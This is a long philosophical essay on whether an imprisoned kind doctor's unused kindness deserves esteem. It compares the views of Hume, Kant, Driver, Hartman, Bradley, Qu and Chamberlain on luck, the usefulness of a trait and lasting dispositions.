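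Hume accepts that praise can shape people, but he denies that it could create moral feeling. Some philosophers had claimed that all moral distinctions come from skilful politicians, who used ideas of honour and shame to make people serve the public. Many readers associated this view with Bernard Mandeville, though, as Korsgaard notes, he denied meaning that virtue was unreal or not worth having. Hume replies that if people had no natural feeling of approval, politicians could never have stirred it up, and words like "laudable" would have meant nothing to them. *Hume on the Artificial Virtues* (Sayre-McCord, 2014) describes the smaller role that Hume leaves to politicians and parents, who help to give people a sense of honour and duty by building on a sense of virtue they already have. So for Hume, the wish to encourage kindness might strengthen our esteem for the prisoner but could not be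 its source.

The usefulness of praise is also probably not the right kind of reason for it. Suppose the doctor who treats his patients well only for the fees becomes famous for his devotion, and stories about him draw dozens of kind young people into medicine. Praising his kindness would then do a great deal of good, even though he isn't kind. So a reason to say that someone is good may not be a reason to believe it.

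Suppose that only a gaoler knows what the prisoner is like, and that he will never tell anyone. His esteem for the prisoner then cannot encourage anybody. We can't justify it by saying that such esteem *usually* encourages kindness, because that would be valuing the esteem by its usual tendency when it has no effect, which is the kind of valuing we were trying to justify.

Hume's theory of justice suggests a better defence. He thinks that single acts of justice can do harm, as when judges take from a poor man to give to a rich one, and that we approve of them because the whole system of law is useful. He also thinks that we approve of every instance of a generally beneficial motive, and Chamberlain considers his main evidence to be our approval of harmful honesty, such as repaying a loan to a miser. A town might likewise have good reason to esteem every kind person. If people withheld their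 esteem whenever kindness had become useless, they would have to investigate everybody's luck, and would often get it wrong. The gaoler's esteem would then follow a useful rule, even though it does no good in this case.

This defence rests on a guess that a rule with exceptions would encourage less kindness. Hume's comparison of justice with kindness also gives the defence little support. In his view, each act of relieving distress does good by itself, so kindness needs no wider system to explain its merit.

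If the point of praise is to encourage useful dispositions, we should treat the prisoner differently from a lazy man with the same abilities. Hume observes that a lazy man's friends will say he has a sound mind but hates business, and could do well if he applied himself. Hume still calls indolence a fault, and a very great one if extreme. If a town praised unused abilities without asking why they were unused, it would encourage idleness as well as kindness.

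### Kant's jewel

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant offers a justification that doesn't depend on the good effects of either the character or the praise. He begins his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) by claiming that only a good will is good without qualification. Intelligence, courage and self-control can all make a villain more dangerous. He then imagines a good will that, through bad luck, lacks the power to carry out its purposes and achieves nothing despite its greatest efforts. He says it would still shine by itself like a jewel, because it has its full worth in itself. The will's usefulness would be like the jewel's setting, which makes the jewel easier to handle and attracts people who know little about jewels, but doesn't make it more valuable.

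Kant and Hume could therefore both rank the prisoner as high as the town doctor. Sayre-McCord notes that both think the moral standing of an action depends on why the person did it. But they would give opposite reasons for esteeming the prisoner. In a country where every attempt to relieve suffering had made it worse for generations, and nobody could discover why, Hume would have to say that kindness had lost whatever merit came from its usefulness to others. For Kant, the will to help people would be worth as much there as anywhere else.

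Kant and Hume also disagree about which motive deserves esteem. Kant says that a person who helps others out of natural sympathy deserves praise and encouragement, but that his action lacks the genuine moral worth it would have if he did it from duty. Hume holds that a sense of duty can be a good motive, but only a secondary one, because to call an action our duty we must already have in mind some other good motive for doing it, such as kindness.

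Sayre-McCord compares the problem to two people who each want only to satisfy the other's desires. Neither has a motive to do anything in particular. Likewise, if the only virtuous motive were to do whatever a virtuous motive requires, someone with only that motive would have no motive to do anything in particular. Kant would reply that people with a good will do have definite guidance, because they act only on principles that they could will everybody to follow. Philosophers still dispute whether people can use this test to work out what to do.

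So Hume and Kant might admire different prisoners. If the prisoner longs to cure people because their suffering moves him, Hume admires him without reservation, while Kant finds him amiable but does not yet see a good will in him. Kant does see one if the prisoner is cold by temperament but has tried everything in his power to reach the sick because he thinks he ought to. Effort matters because Kant says that a good will is more than a wish and involves summoning every means in its control. A warm-hearted prisoner who never tried to get out might not meet that standard.

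Kant expects readers to find it strange that a will could have absolute worth regardless of its use. He replies by assuming that nature gives living things the powers best suited to their purposes. If our purpose were happiness, he argues, instinct would have guided us better than reason, which often makes people less content. He concludes that the purpose of reason is to produce a will that is good in itself. Without the assumption about nature, the argument fails, and his claim that a good will would shine like a jewel even if it achieved nothing has to rest on the reader's own conviction.

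A follower of Hume will ask why anyone should care about a will that neither helps nor pleases anybody. Sayre-McCord imagines Hume asking a similar question of people who say that pleasure is valuable no matter whose it is. What reason do we have to care about people whom neither our sympathy nor any other feeling can reach?

Still, Kant's view has a clear advantage in explaining the merit of the kind prisoner in the dungeon, because it makes that merit entirely his own. Hume derives the merit of kindness from the good it usually does, and other people's kindness does that good. So on Hume's view the prisoner's merit depends, in a sense, on kind people who had better luck.

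### Can it be a mistake to praise success?

Expressivist theories hold that someone who calls a person virtuous is expressing a feeling or attitude rather than describing a fact. Hume's theory is an ancestor of these, although scholars disagree about whether he was an expressivist himself. Suppose the town doctor cured a man's child, and the father says that this doctor is a better man than the prisoner. If his words only express what he feels, nothing is wrong with them, since he does feel more for the town doctor.

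Sayre-McCord argues that Hume can say the father is wrong. He distinguishes between feeling approval of a trait, judging it to be a virtue, and its really being a virtue. On his reading of Hume, a trait is a virtue if and only if it would win moral approval from the general point of view. Similarly, a red box looks brown in some lights, but someone who calls it brown is mistaken, because people have settled on daylight and normal eyesight as the standard for judging colour. The town doctor's good luck makes the father see him more favourably. From the general point of view, where we separate luck from disposition, we would approve of the two doctors equally.

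A person's feelings can also be weaker than his verdict. *A Philosopher in his Closet* (Gill 1996) opens with a passage in which Hume describes a philosopher who contemplates characters alone in his study. The abstract view moves him so little that he "scarce feels the difference between vice and virtue", though presumably he could still tell which is which.

An expressivist who follows Hume therefore can't say that a verdict expresses whatever the speaker feels at the time, but he could say that it expresses acceptance of a standard for such feelings. Then a father who accepts the general point of view, but judges which doctor is better by the cure, goes against a standard he accepts. The expressivist could instead say that the father has a false belief about what he would feel from that point of view. This makes the mistake easy to understand, but it turns the verdict into a belief about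 a matter of fact, which abandons expressivism. It also seems to give reason a larger part in moral judgment than Hume wanted. Sayre-McCord acknowledges that the gap between feeling and judgment complicates Hume's arguments against the rationalists.

Chamberlain's reading avoids this difficulty. If, as Chamberlain argues, we feel the same calm moral approval for every instance of a trait, a verdict can express that feeling directly. The father's mistake is then to express his gratitude in words that other people use to express approval.

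On any of these accounts, the father is mistaken by the standards of a practice that could have been different. Sayre-McCord remarks that if human eyes became sensitive to ultraviolet light, we might well change the conditions under which we judge colours. Likewise, in a town where people ranked doctors strictly by their cures and taught their children to do the same, a father who put the town doctor first would make no mistake by local standards. Hume could warn the townspeople that their doctors will learn to avoid the dying, and Kant could tell them that they are admiring the setting and ignoring the jewel. But neither could prove them wrong just by pointing out that people elsewhere use the word "virtue" differently.

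## Which circumstances decide whether a trait counts as useful?

If kindness deserves esteem for the good it usually does, our verdict on the imprisoned doctor depends on which cases we count as usual. His kindness never achieves anything in his cell, though kind doctors in general cure people most of the time. Hume contrasts the "natural tendency" of a character with the "particular accidents" that block it, but he gives no rule for deciding which of a person's circumstances are accidents.

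### An average over circumstances

A simple formula makes it easier to see what depends on this choice. Hume has no such formula, and nobody can really measure good in units, so the numbers below are invented. We list the circumstances in which a person with the trait might find himself. For each one we estimate how likely it is, and how much good the trait does there compared with what would have happened without it. Then we multiply the two figures and add up the products:

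> value of a trait = the sum, over all circumstances, of (how likely the circumstance is) × (how much good the trait does in it)

The probabilities add up to 1, and harm counts as negative good.

Suppose that 90% of strangers who ask for help on the road are in real trouble, and that stopping for one of them does 10 units of good. The other 10% are robbers, and stopping for one of them does 20 units of harm. A readiness to stop is therefore worth an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = +7. A traveller who stops once and meets a robber gets a result of −20, but his trait is still worth +7, the same as everyone else's, because the average covers what people with the trait can expect to meet.

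If robbers take over the roads, so that only 20% of the strangers are honest, the value becomes 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−20) = 2 − 16 = −14. The travellers are as kind as before, but their readiness to stop now does more harm than good. With these amounts, the good and harm balance when two thirds of the strangers are honest.

We can treat the prisoner the same way. Suppose that one kind doctor in a thousand ends up in a dungeon, where his kindness does nothing, and that each of the others does 10 units of good. Then kindness in a doctor is worth 9.99 units on average, and the prisoner has that trait as much as anybody. But a critic of Hume could insist on using the probabilities for this particular man, who is certain to stay in his cell, and then his kindness is worth 0. Both calculations are correct, so we can't use the arithmetic to choose between the probabilities.

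We also have to judge a trait by the average good it does per use, not the total. Hartman and Bronson explain why in *Consequentialism and Virtue*, a survey of theories on which good effects make a trait a virtue, using an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. If we went by totals, wit might turn out to be a better virtue than justice just because people are witty more often than they are just. Averaging avoids this but can also give odd results. If someone were witty only once in the history of the world, and it happened to do enormous good, wit would have a very high average.

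### The actual world

The most obvious choice is to take the probabilities from what really happens, as the philosopher Julia Driver (2001) does in *A Consequentialist Theory of Virtue*. She defines a virtue as a character trait that "produces more good ...". The word "systematically" excludes traits that do good once by a fluke. By good she means, roughly, the flourishing of society. A trait need not do as much good as possible to qualify.

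Driver counts the effects of a trait in everybody who has it. She can therefore agree with Hume that the kindness of the prisoner in the dungeon is a virtue, since kindness does so much good elsewhere. Bradley thinks it may seem odd that one person's virtue depends on other people's results, and he suggests judging a trait both by its results in general and by its results in the particular person. A diplomat's honesty is then a virtue insofar as honesty in general does good, and a vice insofar as his own honesty does harm in his job. Hartman and Bronson reject this proposal because they don't think the ordinary idea of virtue includes judging a trait by its results in one person. A follower of Hume should probably reject it too, since the prisoner's kindness has no results of its own.

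Hume observes that we sometimes gently blame a person for being "too good" when he cares for others more than his part in society requires. We still regard such kindness as a virtue even though it has stopped being useful, and Hume infers that kindness does not owe all its merit to its usefulness. Driver offers another explanation, which is that a trait can do good in general but occasionally fail to do so. If a readiness to stop for strangers does more good than harm overall, it is still a virtue on the day it leads the traveller to a robber, and this may be why his friends scold him so gently.

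Driver sometimes averages over a particular context rather than the whole world, so a trait can be a virtue in one time or place and not in another. She argues that chastity was once a virtue because unchaste women faced disaster, and that it stopped being one when birth control and paternity tests made that disaster avoidable. Aggression may have been a virtue in ancient times and lost that status since.

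Hartman (2015), in *Utilitarian Moral Virtue, Admiration, and Luck*, objects that if a trait is judged by its average effects in each place, people could become better or worse just by travelling. His example is Jane Austen's Jane Bennet, whom Driver credits with "blind charity", a habit of seeing people's good qualities and missing their faults. This makes Jane pleasant company in rural England, but in Nazi Germany it would keep her from noticing terrible injustice. She might therefore go from good to bad as soon as she arrived in Germany, before doing anything there, because the effects of other people's blind charity already count. Her moral character could change daily if she visited a different place of this kind each day.

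This objection matters for the prisoner because soldiers have carried him from a place where kindness does good to one where it doesn't. If a dungeon counted as a separate context, he would lose his virtue by being imprisoned, which Hume denied. Driver draws the boundaries wherever it is useful, and she could reasonably say that one cell is too small to need its own average. It is less clear what she should say about a prison colony of ten thousand people that lasts for a century.

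Hartman considers a solution in which Jane's worth as a person depends on how her traits would do in every actual context, wherever she is. He rejects it mainly because, if asked what kind of person Jane is, we would have to give the strange answer that she is good relative to England, bad relative to Nazi Germany, and so on for every other context.

Judging a trait by its average results does not correct for unusual circumstances when they affect everyone who has the trait. Hartman takes an example from Bradley about a man called Lucky, the only malicious person in his world. Lucky coughs whenever he starts to insult someone, birds fly into the path of his bullets, and his phone alerts his victims that he is coming. Malice does no harm in that world, so on Driver's definition it is not a vice there. Bradley also imagines a world in which no one is ever in need. Generosity does no good there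 because nobody has a chance to use it, so on the same definition it is not a virtue.

A prisoner who was the only kind person in the history of the world would be in the same position as Lucky. His kindness would have no good effects anywhere, and Driver could not call it a virtue. Hume might have trouble with this case too, because his explanation depends on our having seen kind people relieve others, which nobody in that world would have seen.

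### Cruelty that does good

A trait's actual effects can also make a virtue of something that looks like a vice. Driver imagines a species called the Mutors, whose children live twice as long if somebody beats them when they are exactly 5.57 years old. A few Mutors have an intense desire to beat children of that age and no other. Parents bring their children to these beaters so that the children will live longer. The beaters flog them violently, and only because they enjoy it. In Hartman's telling, we may assume that the beaters don't even know about the benefit.

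If a beating takes 5 units of good from the child and the extra years add 100, the beaters' trait produces a net gain of 95 each time they act on it, so it is a moral virtue on Driver's definition. She admits that this seems wrong to her too. She had to invent a species because she thinks all human moral virtues do involve good intentions, since people who aim at something good usually bring it about. She uses the Mutors to show that this connection could fail, and that where it does, whether a trait is a virtue depends on its effects.

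Driver offers two defences of this result. One is an error theory, an explanation of why a false judgment seems true to us. Among human beings, good intentions and good effects go together so closely that we wrongly think virtue requires good intentions. The beaters' desire also resembles the desires of human child abusers, which do great harm, so we extend our verdict on human cruelty to creatures among whom this particular cruelty is useful.

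This explanation closely resembles Hume's account of general rules. Hume uses that habit of the imagination to explain why we approve of the prisoner, while Driver uses it to dismiss our disapproval of the beaters. The two cases differ in what the average covers, which gives Hume's followers a reply to a critic who says they can't trust the habit in one case and distrust it in the other. The prisoner's kindness is a type of trait that does good where he comes from. The beaters' trait does good in every case among Mutors, and its average effect is bad only if we include the effects of cruelty among human beings, a different species.

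Hartman replies that error theories are hard to refute but also hard to support with evidence. He thinks this leaves a stalemate in which Driver's theory is still at a disadvantage, because it has to explain away a central part of what people mean by virtue. Driver can't answer that she has given the word a new meaning, because she aimed to explain our ordinary understanding of virtue at least as well as Aristotle and Kant do. Both of them can easily say that the beaters' trait is not a virtue.

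Driver's other defence is an analogy. Parents who take a child to be vaccinated know that the needle will frighten and hurt her. They want a doctor who does it quickly and well, and they will seek him out whether he is motivated by concern for the child, by his income or by what his colleagues think of him. Mutor parents value the beaters in the same way, and Driver takes this as a reason to call the beaters' trait a virtue.

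This doctor is much like the one who treats his patients well only for the fees, whom Hume would rank below the prisoner. Hartman replies that anyone who doubts that the beaters' trait is a virtue will doubt the doctor's for the same reason, so the analogy cannot help. He adds that parents can value a trait highly without its being a moral virtue, as Driver herself accepts. She describes a person who smells so good that tension eases and quarrels stop whenever he enters a room. His smell does good as regularly as any virtue, but she won't call it a moral virtue because it isn't a trait of mind. Hartman suggests also excluding useful traits with bad intentions from the moral virtues.

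Hartman also asks us to suppose that the beaters' trait and benevolence do exactly the same amount of good each time anyone acts on them. Most of us would say that a benevolent person is better than a beater who is otherwise the same, but Driver must say that they are equally good.

*What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?*, a chapter in *Oxford Studies in Normative Ethics*, offers a way to keep Hume's interest in effects without admiring the beaters. It separates two questions that Driver answers together. When we ask which dispositions to encourage in our children, we should look mostly at what those dispositions do for people. When we ask whether a particular person has a virtue, we should look at whether his motives match the reasons that make the disposition worth encouraging. The beatings are desirable because they lead to longer lives, but the beaters don't care about longer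 lives, so they don't have a virtue. The prisoner does, because he wants to relieve the sick, and that relief is why people should encourage kindness.

Under this proposal, the prisoner ranks above the doctor who works for fees, as Hume wanted. It also fits his view that actions are only signs of motives. But a disposition worth encouraging on safe roads may not be worth encouraging on roads full of robbers, so we still need to know which circumstances to count when deciding whether to encourage it.

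### Circumstances that could easily have arisen

Bradley proposed in 2005 that we count some effects that a trait never actually has, and Hartman defends the same change. Philosophers call the ways things might have gone possible worlds, and a world is nearby if it differs only a little from ours. For Hartman, a moral virtue is a disposition that systematically produces good both in a world and in the worlds near it.

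Lucky's malice is then a vice, because in most of the worlds close to his own he does a great deal of harm. If one bird had flown a foot further to the left, his bullet would have hit somebody. Generosity is a virtue even where no one is in need, as long as some people might easily have been. The only kind person in history still has a virtue, provided that the soldiers might easily have failed to catch him. This brings the theory closer to Hume's remark about the happiness that empty land *would* give to inhabitants.

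Driver had considered and rejected this view. She asks why nearby worlds should be especially important, and gives the example of Sally, whose mother narrowly escaped a truck and raised her well. Sally's high spirits do good. In many nearby worlds, the truck killed her mother, nobody disciplined Sally, and her high spirits are disruptive. Driver thinks it makes no sense to call Sally's high spirits a vice because of what happens in those worlds.

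Hartman answers that Sally doesn't have the same disposition in both places. Her mother's training turned her high spirits into a different trait from the untrained kind, so no single trait helps in one place and harms in the other. This seems right, and it also applies to the prisoner. If ten years in a cell have made him bitter, we should no longer judge him by what his earlier kindness would do, because prison has changed his disposition as well as blocking its effects.

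In a second version of the story, Sally's high spirits do good in our world through "some cosmic fluke" but not in nearby possible worlds. Driver still calls them a virtue. She argues that moral evaluation has the practical purpose of giving evidence of how reliably a person produces good, and that what happens in other worlds has little practical importance in this one.

Hartman thinks the practical purpose of calling someone virtuous supports his side, because we want to know what to expect from that person. He compares two racehorses, Thunder and Lightning, that have each won all five of their races. Thunder is slow in practice and won only because all the leading horses fell every time, while Lightning is faster than the others. Anybody would bet on Lightning in the next race. Likewise, people who knew that Sally's good record was a fluke would not rely on her high spirits tomorrow. Hartman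 concludes that the reliability we want in a virtuous person is a make-up that makes success likely, rather than a record of success.

His argument is persuasive about the future. It seems weaker about a life that has ended, because nothing is left to predict and Driver could say that the record of results is all we need. It suits the prisoner very well, though, since he has no such record and might one day go free.

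Hartman grants that considering nearby worlds doesn't solve the problem of the Mutors. Beating a Mutor child at 5.57 years old doubles its lifespan because of how Mutor bodies work, and they work that way in all nearby worlds. The disposition to beat children at that age therefore does good reliably in Hartman's preferred sense, so he too must call it a virtue. His version excludes bad dispositions only when they do good by luck.

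"Nearby" is also vague, and whether a trait counts as a virtue can depend on what it means. On the roads where only 20% of strangers are honest, a single bad harvest might have driven the other 80% to robbery. If we count only the actual world, a readiness to stop is worth −14. If we give equal weight to the world in which the harvest was good, where it is worth +7, the average is −3.5. If we give the good harvest three quarters of the weight, the average is +1.75, and the trait is a virtue again. To choose between these figures, we would need to know how easily the harvest could have been good and how much that ought to count, and Hartman gives no measure of either.

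### What people know about the effects

Someone might prefer to use the probabilities a person can reasonably estimate from his evidence. A traveller who hasn't heard about the robbers still thinks 90% of strangers are honest. A readiness to stop is worth +7 by his evidence, although it is actually worth −14.

Judging traits by their expected effects would protect a person's virtue from some kinds of luck. Hartman and Bronson point out that Lucky can expect his malice to do harm, so it is a vice whatever the birds do. But in a world where no one is ever in need, people would not expect helpfulness to do any good, so it would still not be a virtue. The Mutors also remain a problem. If they know nothing of the benefit of beating children, they expect only to cause pain, and their trait is a vice. If they learn of the benefit and go on flogging children purely for fun, they expect to do good,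 and the trait becomes a virtue. Driver's objection to using expected effects is more general, because she wants virtue to stay connected to what happens in the world.

In *Of Benevolence*, the second section of his later book on morals, Hume gives examples of things people praised until they learned more about their effects. One is giving money to beggars, which we naturally praise because it seems to relieve the poor. When we notice that it encourages idleness and debauchery, we come to see this kind of charity as a weakness more than a virtue. Another is tyrannicide, which the ancients admired because it rid the world of some tyrants and seemed to frighten the rest. Hume thinks we have since learned from history that it makes rulers more suspicious and cruel.

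These examples differ from the one in which robbers take over the roads, where circumstances changed and a trait that used to do good began to do harm. Here the effects of giving to beggars stayed the same, and people came to understand them better. Hume describes this as taking back our first opinion, which makes sense only if that opinion was wrong when we held it. So he seems to think that a trait's real tendency decides whether it is a virtue, not the tendency people believed it had at the time. Whether alms encourage idleness is a question of fact, and if Hume was wrong about it, we should take back his opinion too.

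Hume still considers what evidence people had when he judges them as individuals. One of his examples of a tyrant-killer is Brutus, whom he had praised in the *Treatise* as a renowned patriot. He later says that we treat Brutus with indulgence because of the prejudices of his times, but that he is a very poor model to imitate. We can excuse Brutus for what he couldn't have known and still not advise anyone to be like him.

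*What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* describes a similar case. In a society where everyone believes that responsible parents beat their children, a mother who doesn't want to hurt her children might beat them out of duty. She may be blameless, but her disposition was never a virtue, since it did the children no good. The same chapter describes a woman who gives money to her addicted sister out of compassion and so keeps the addiction going.

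Hume condemns giving to beggars but not compassion in general, so whether a trait counts as useful depends on how narrowly we describe it. A broadly described trait covers many cases, and its average result is fairly steady. If we describe it very narrowly, as in "kindness in a man whom soldiers have locked in a cell", every case is a failure. Hume can object to this description because the cell is not part of the man's character. But a habit of handing coins to anyone who asks is part of the giver's character, and he could give it up and remain compassionate, perhaps by paying for a school.

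### The ordinary state of society

Another option is to judge a trait by its average usefulness in the normal conditions of human life, ignoring extreme ones. Hume comes close to this in *Of Justice* when he explains why justice is a virtue. By justice he means mainly respect for property and promises, and he thinks its whole merit comes from its usefulness to the public. To show this, he imagines changing the circumstances until justice is no longer useful.

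Hume first imagines that nature supplies everybody with more than they could want. Nobody would bother to claim property, just as nobody now claims to own the air. Justice would be "an idle ceremonial" and would have no place among the virtues, although every other social virtue would flourish. Much the same would happen if things were as scarce as they are now but people cared about one another as much as about themselves, as families nearly do already.

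Extreme scarcity has the same effect on justice. After a shipwreck, Hume thinks, it is no crime to seize whatever might save your life, without asking who owned it. People in a besieged city will not starve to death rather than take food that belongs to someone else. Even in less urgent shortages, governments open private granaries without the owners' consent.

Hume concludes that the ordinary condition of society lies between these extremes. We favour ourselves and our friends, but we can learn the advantages of fairness. We find few ready-made goods in nature, but we can produce plenty by working. Rules of property do a great deal of good in those conditions, which is why we regard justice as a virtue.

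Hume holds that respect for property stops being a virtue in the besieged city. If you make justice totally useless, he writes, "you thereby totally destroy its essence", and nobody is obliged to observe it. But if we simply averaged over these ordinary conditions, we would have to call respect for property a virtue there too, as we do with the unlucky traveller's readiness to stop. So Hume treats a siege quite differently from a dungeon, though in both a good quality has stopped being useful to anybody.

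A siege may differ from a dungeon because it changes the circumstances of everyone in the city at once. Another possible reason is that justice, unlike kindness, does good only as a shared system. When other people stop respecting property, one person's honesty has no system to support, but a kind man released from a dungeon can still do good on his own.

Hume's next example is harder to fit to either explanation, because it concerns one person's bad luck. A virtuous man falls into the company of ruffians, far from any law or government, who grab what they can without thinking of the consequences. Hume says the man must arm himself with any sword or shield he can take, no matter whose it is. In Hume's view, the man's regard for justice is no longer useful to himself or to others, so he must consider only his own safety.

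However, Hume never says that this man has stopped being virtuous. His situation changes what he ought to do, but his character can stay the same. We would expect him to respect his neighbour's sword again as soon as he got home. On this reading he is like the prisoner, whose good disposition is also kept by fortune from taking its usual form. Hume's remark about destroying the essence of justice would then be about rules and obligations, and would not mean that a just person loses his merit whenever he enters a lawless place.

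The ordinary state of society is a convenient standard, since people know roughly what it is like and don't need to speculate about other worlds. But that state can change. If a siege lasted for three generations, its conditions would be normal for everyone inside. Hume's standard doesn't settle whether the besieged should judge by their own lives or by those of people in peaceful cities.

### One prisoner and a world where kindness fails

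Bradley imagines a place called Horribleland, where earthquakes, floods and volcanoes cause almost constant suffering, resources are very scarce, and dangerous monsters attack people everywhere. Even the best character imaginable could only make things slightly less bad. If a virtue has to produce more good than not, compassion is not a virtue in Horribleland. Bradley finds this very implausible in the case of a woman who spends her whole life preventing suffering there.

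He concludes that a trait is a virtue if it has better consequences than the relevant alternatives. If people in Horribleland are 5 units worse off on average after an act of compassion and 20 units worse off after indifference, then compassion is better by 15 units. Hartman and Bronson think that Driver can reach the same verdict without changing her definition, as long as she counts preventing suffering as a good effect. She seems to do so already, since on her view chastity was a virtue because it prevented disasters.

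Hartman and Bronson accept that if Horribleland were so much worse that compassion increased suffering on average, even counting all the suffering it prevents, there would be no virtues there. They point out that many philosophers, including some modern followers of Aristotle, think a person can't have a virtue without somewhat favorable circumstances. They also deny that compassion would fail there by bad luck, because its failure is built into the place and would occur in nearly all nearby possible worlds. If Horribleland had only just become so terrible, and might easily have been pleasant, they would still call compassion a virtue there.

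One prisoner changes none of this, because he hardly moves the average across the many cases in which kindness does good. If a tyrant locked up every kind person on earth, the theories would start to disagree. On Driver's view, kindness would remain a virtue for a time because of the good it had done, but if the tyranny lasted long enough, she might have to treat the later age as a separate context in which kindness was not a virtue. Hartman would ask how easily the tyrant could have failed. Hume would probably count the imprisonments as accidents, however many there were, because every prisoner would still have a character fitted to benefit society.

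In the worst version of Horribleland, the fault lies in how the place works, so releasing prisoners would not fix it. Someone who thinks that a good character has worth of its own, as Kant thought of the good will, could still admire the compassionate people there. *What Even Consequentialists Should Say About the Virtues* (2007) defends the view that either good effects or intrinsic value can make a trait a virtue, and a reader who accepts that view could admire them too. Hume could still point to whatever is immediately agreeable in compassion, but he could not praise it for its usefulness. The inhabitants would have seen compassion make things worse all their lives, so meeting a compassionate person would make them think of the harm to come. A visitor from our world might admire that person at first out of habit, but after some years there she would have the same reason to change her mind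 as Hume had about giving money to beggars.

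## How can a character be known when fortune keeps it from acting?

Hume's verdict on the prisoner assumes that the man still has a kind disposition and that we know he has it. Hume's own philosophy makes both assumptions doubtful. He holds that an unused power does not exist, which seems to mean the prisoner has no kindness to admire. He also holds that we cannot observe other people's feelings directly, so even if the prisoner is kind, it is hard to see how a visitor could find out.

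### Powers that nobody uses

Hume, in *Of property and riches*, in Book 2 of the *Treatise*, calls the distinction between a power and its exercise "entirely frivolous". He says we should never credit a man, or anything else, with an ability unless he uses it. According to UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, this claim follows from his theory of causation. Hume thinks our idea of power comes entirely from seeing one kind of thing regularly accompany another, until the mind passes from the first to the second by itself. If that is all we mean by power, it is hard to say what an unused power could be.

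The imprisoned doctor has treated nobody since the soldiers locked him up, so strictly speaking he has no ability to cure people. If kindness is a power to relieve suffering, he seems to have lost that too. The town doctor would then have a better character as well as better luck. Hume could not separate fortune from disposition and so rank the two men equally.

Hume adds that this strict view is "not the philosophy of our passions". He does not feel in his enemy's power when the man passes him in the street wearing a sword, even if he is unarmed himself, because fear of the law restrains the enemy as firmly as iron would. He would feel differently about someone who could punish or reward him at will and had nothing to fear. We know from experience that the first man will not strike and that the second might. Hume concludes that in ordinary life we think a person has a power if he will probably,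 or at least possibly, use it. That prospect can make us uneasy even if he never harms us.

This looser notion does not obviously help the prisoner. Hume says he is as safe from the man with the sword as if that man were in chains, and the prisoner is actually locked up. If the prisoner is certain to die in his cell, he has no chance of treating another patient. By the standard Hume applies to the man with the sword, the prisoner has no power to do good.

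Hume's next example is closer to the case of the prisoner in the dungeon. A miser delights in the pleasures that his money could buy, although he has kept it for forty years without spending any. Hume says that the miser could not conclude by reasoning that these pleasures are nearer than if he owned nothing. But no external obstacle stands in his way, so he imagines them as close. Like the spectator who approves of the prisoner, he responds to an effect that he has good reason not to expect. However, the miser's illusion depends on his being free to spend the money. To explain our approval of the prisoner, Hume must also claim that the imagination overlooks an external obstacle, as he does in the passage on virtue in rags.

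So people do treat unused powers as real. Whether it can be true that the prisoner is kind depends on what a disposition is.

### Lasting traits

Hume calls the qualities that actions reveal "durable principles of the mind". In *Hume's anatomy of virtue*, the philosopher Paul Russell gives the usual interpretation that these principles are character traits such as honesty and courage, and that the virtues are the traits that please us.

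Russell finds the reason for this in Hume's theory of love, hatred, pride and humility. We love or hate people for pleasant or painful things closely connected with them, and a brief connection is too weak to cause these feelings. For example, Hume thinks we take little pride in something we will have for only a small part of our lives. He regards moral approval as a faint kind of love, so it too needs a lasting quality in the person.

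Russell suggests that these lasting traits consist of passions. A passion can become what Hume calls "a settled principle of action" and govern a person's choices over time, so someone's character would be largely a pattern of passions. Russell adds that a passion can show in a person's face or gestures without leading to any intentional action, so the prisoner in the dungeon may still show passions despite being able to do very little.

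Hsueh Qu, in *Hume's Dispositional Account of the Self*, objects that passions do not last long enough to be traits. A broken plate can end a longing, and Hume says we have no perceptions at all in deep sleep. Yet if Roger is cruel, we can resent his cruelty while he is asleep or watching a sitcom and feels no malice. Saying that Roger has a disposition to feel malice does not help if we keep Hume's strict view of power. On that view, a disposition is only the occasions when it shows itself, so if Fred is angry at ten in the morning and at nine in the evening, he has no angry disposition at noon.

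The strict view also cannot explain what we think about people who never get the chance to show a disposition. Qu imagines Tim, who has spent his life in a village without meeting or thinking about people of other races, but who would have abused them if he had met them. Qu also imagines Mary, who sincerely repents on her deathbed and dies before she can behave any better. We might want to say that Tim has a racist disposition and that Mary had changed. Qu cites "virtue in rags" as evidence that Hume, too, cares about dispositions that circumstances have kept from showing.

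Qu concludes that Hume's moral theory needs dispositions that persist even when they aren't showing, and that include what a person would feel in other circumstances. Hume's theory of power has no room for these, so Qu thinks Hume confused two notions of a disposition and that lasting character is, strictly speaking, a fiction. Qu thinks moral judgments could still be correct, just as people can be right that one event causes another even if they wrongly imagine a necessary connection between the objects.

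This defence gives the prisoner a kind of disposition that Hume had called unreal. It also depends on which circumstances count. Qu counts only those that have a real chance of occurring, and a man imprisoned for life may have no real chance of release. But Qu also argues that traits are dispositions to have certain perceptions, and only indirectly dispositions to act. Generosity is then basically a disposition to feel generous, and the prisoner might easily feel generous in his cell on hearing that the gaoler's daughter is ill.

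### A single kind desire

Chamberlain (2026), in *Hume on Characters, Virtues, and "Durable Principles of the Mind"*, agrees with Qu that Hume's strict view of power applies to character, but denies that this causes any trouble, because he thinks Hume never required virtues to last. On his reading, a trait is a long but interrupted series of perceptions of the same kind. A man's benevolence consists only of having benevolent desires fairly often. Each of those desires is itself a virtue while it lasts, even in someone otherwise completely selfish.

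Chamberlain's evidence includes Hume's official definition of virtue, in his later book on morals, as any "mental action or quality" that wins a spectator's approval. For Hume, all mental actions are perceptions, and perceptions are brief. Chamberlain also cites Hume's discussion of a wilful murder, where Hume looks for the vice and finds only "certain passions, motives, volitions and thoughts", never mentioning a lasting trait. Besides, we blame a mild man who commits a crime of passion, even though he acted out of character.

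Chamberlain therefore explains the "durable principles of the mind" differently, as chains of connected perceptions that start before an action and continue after it, perhaps for only a few minutes. Suppose we see a stranger give a homeless man £20. From her worried look, we infer that she noticed him, shared his sadness and wanted to relieve it, and that she is now pleased because he is. Because this chain lasts longer than the act of giving, it lets us connect the gift with her mind. Without such a connection, Chamberlain thinks, we might be pleased by the gift but could not approve of her.

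He admits that "durable" is an odd word for something so short, but he argues that Hume's case against free will requires this sense. Hume claims that if our actions happened by chance, they would come from nothing "durable or constant" in us, and nobody could deserve punishment for them. If only long-lasting traits counted as durable, an opponent could reply that actions come from short-lived states of mind, so the argument works only if those states count as durable too.

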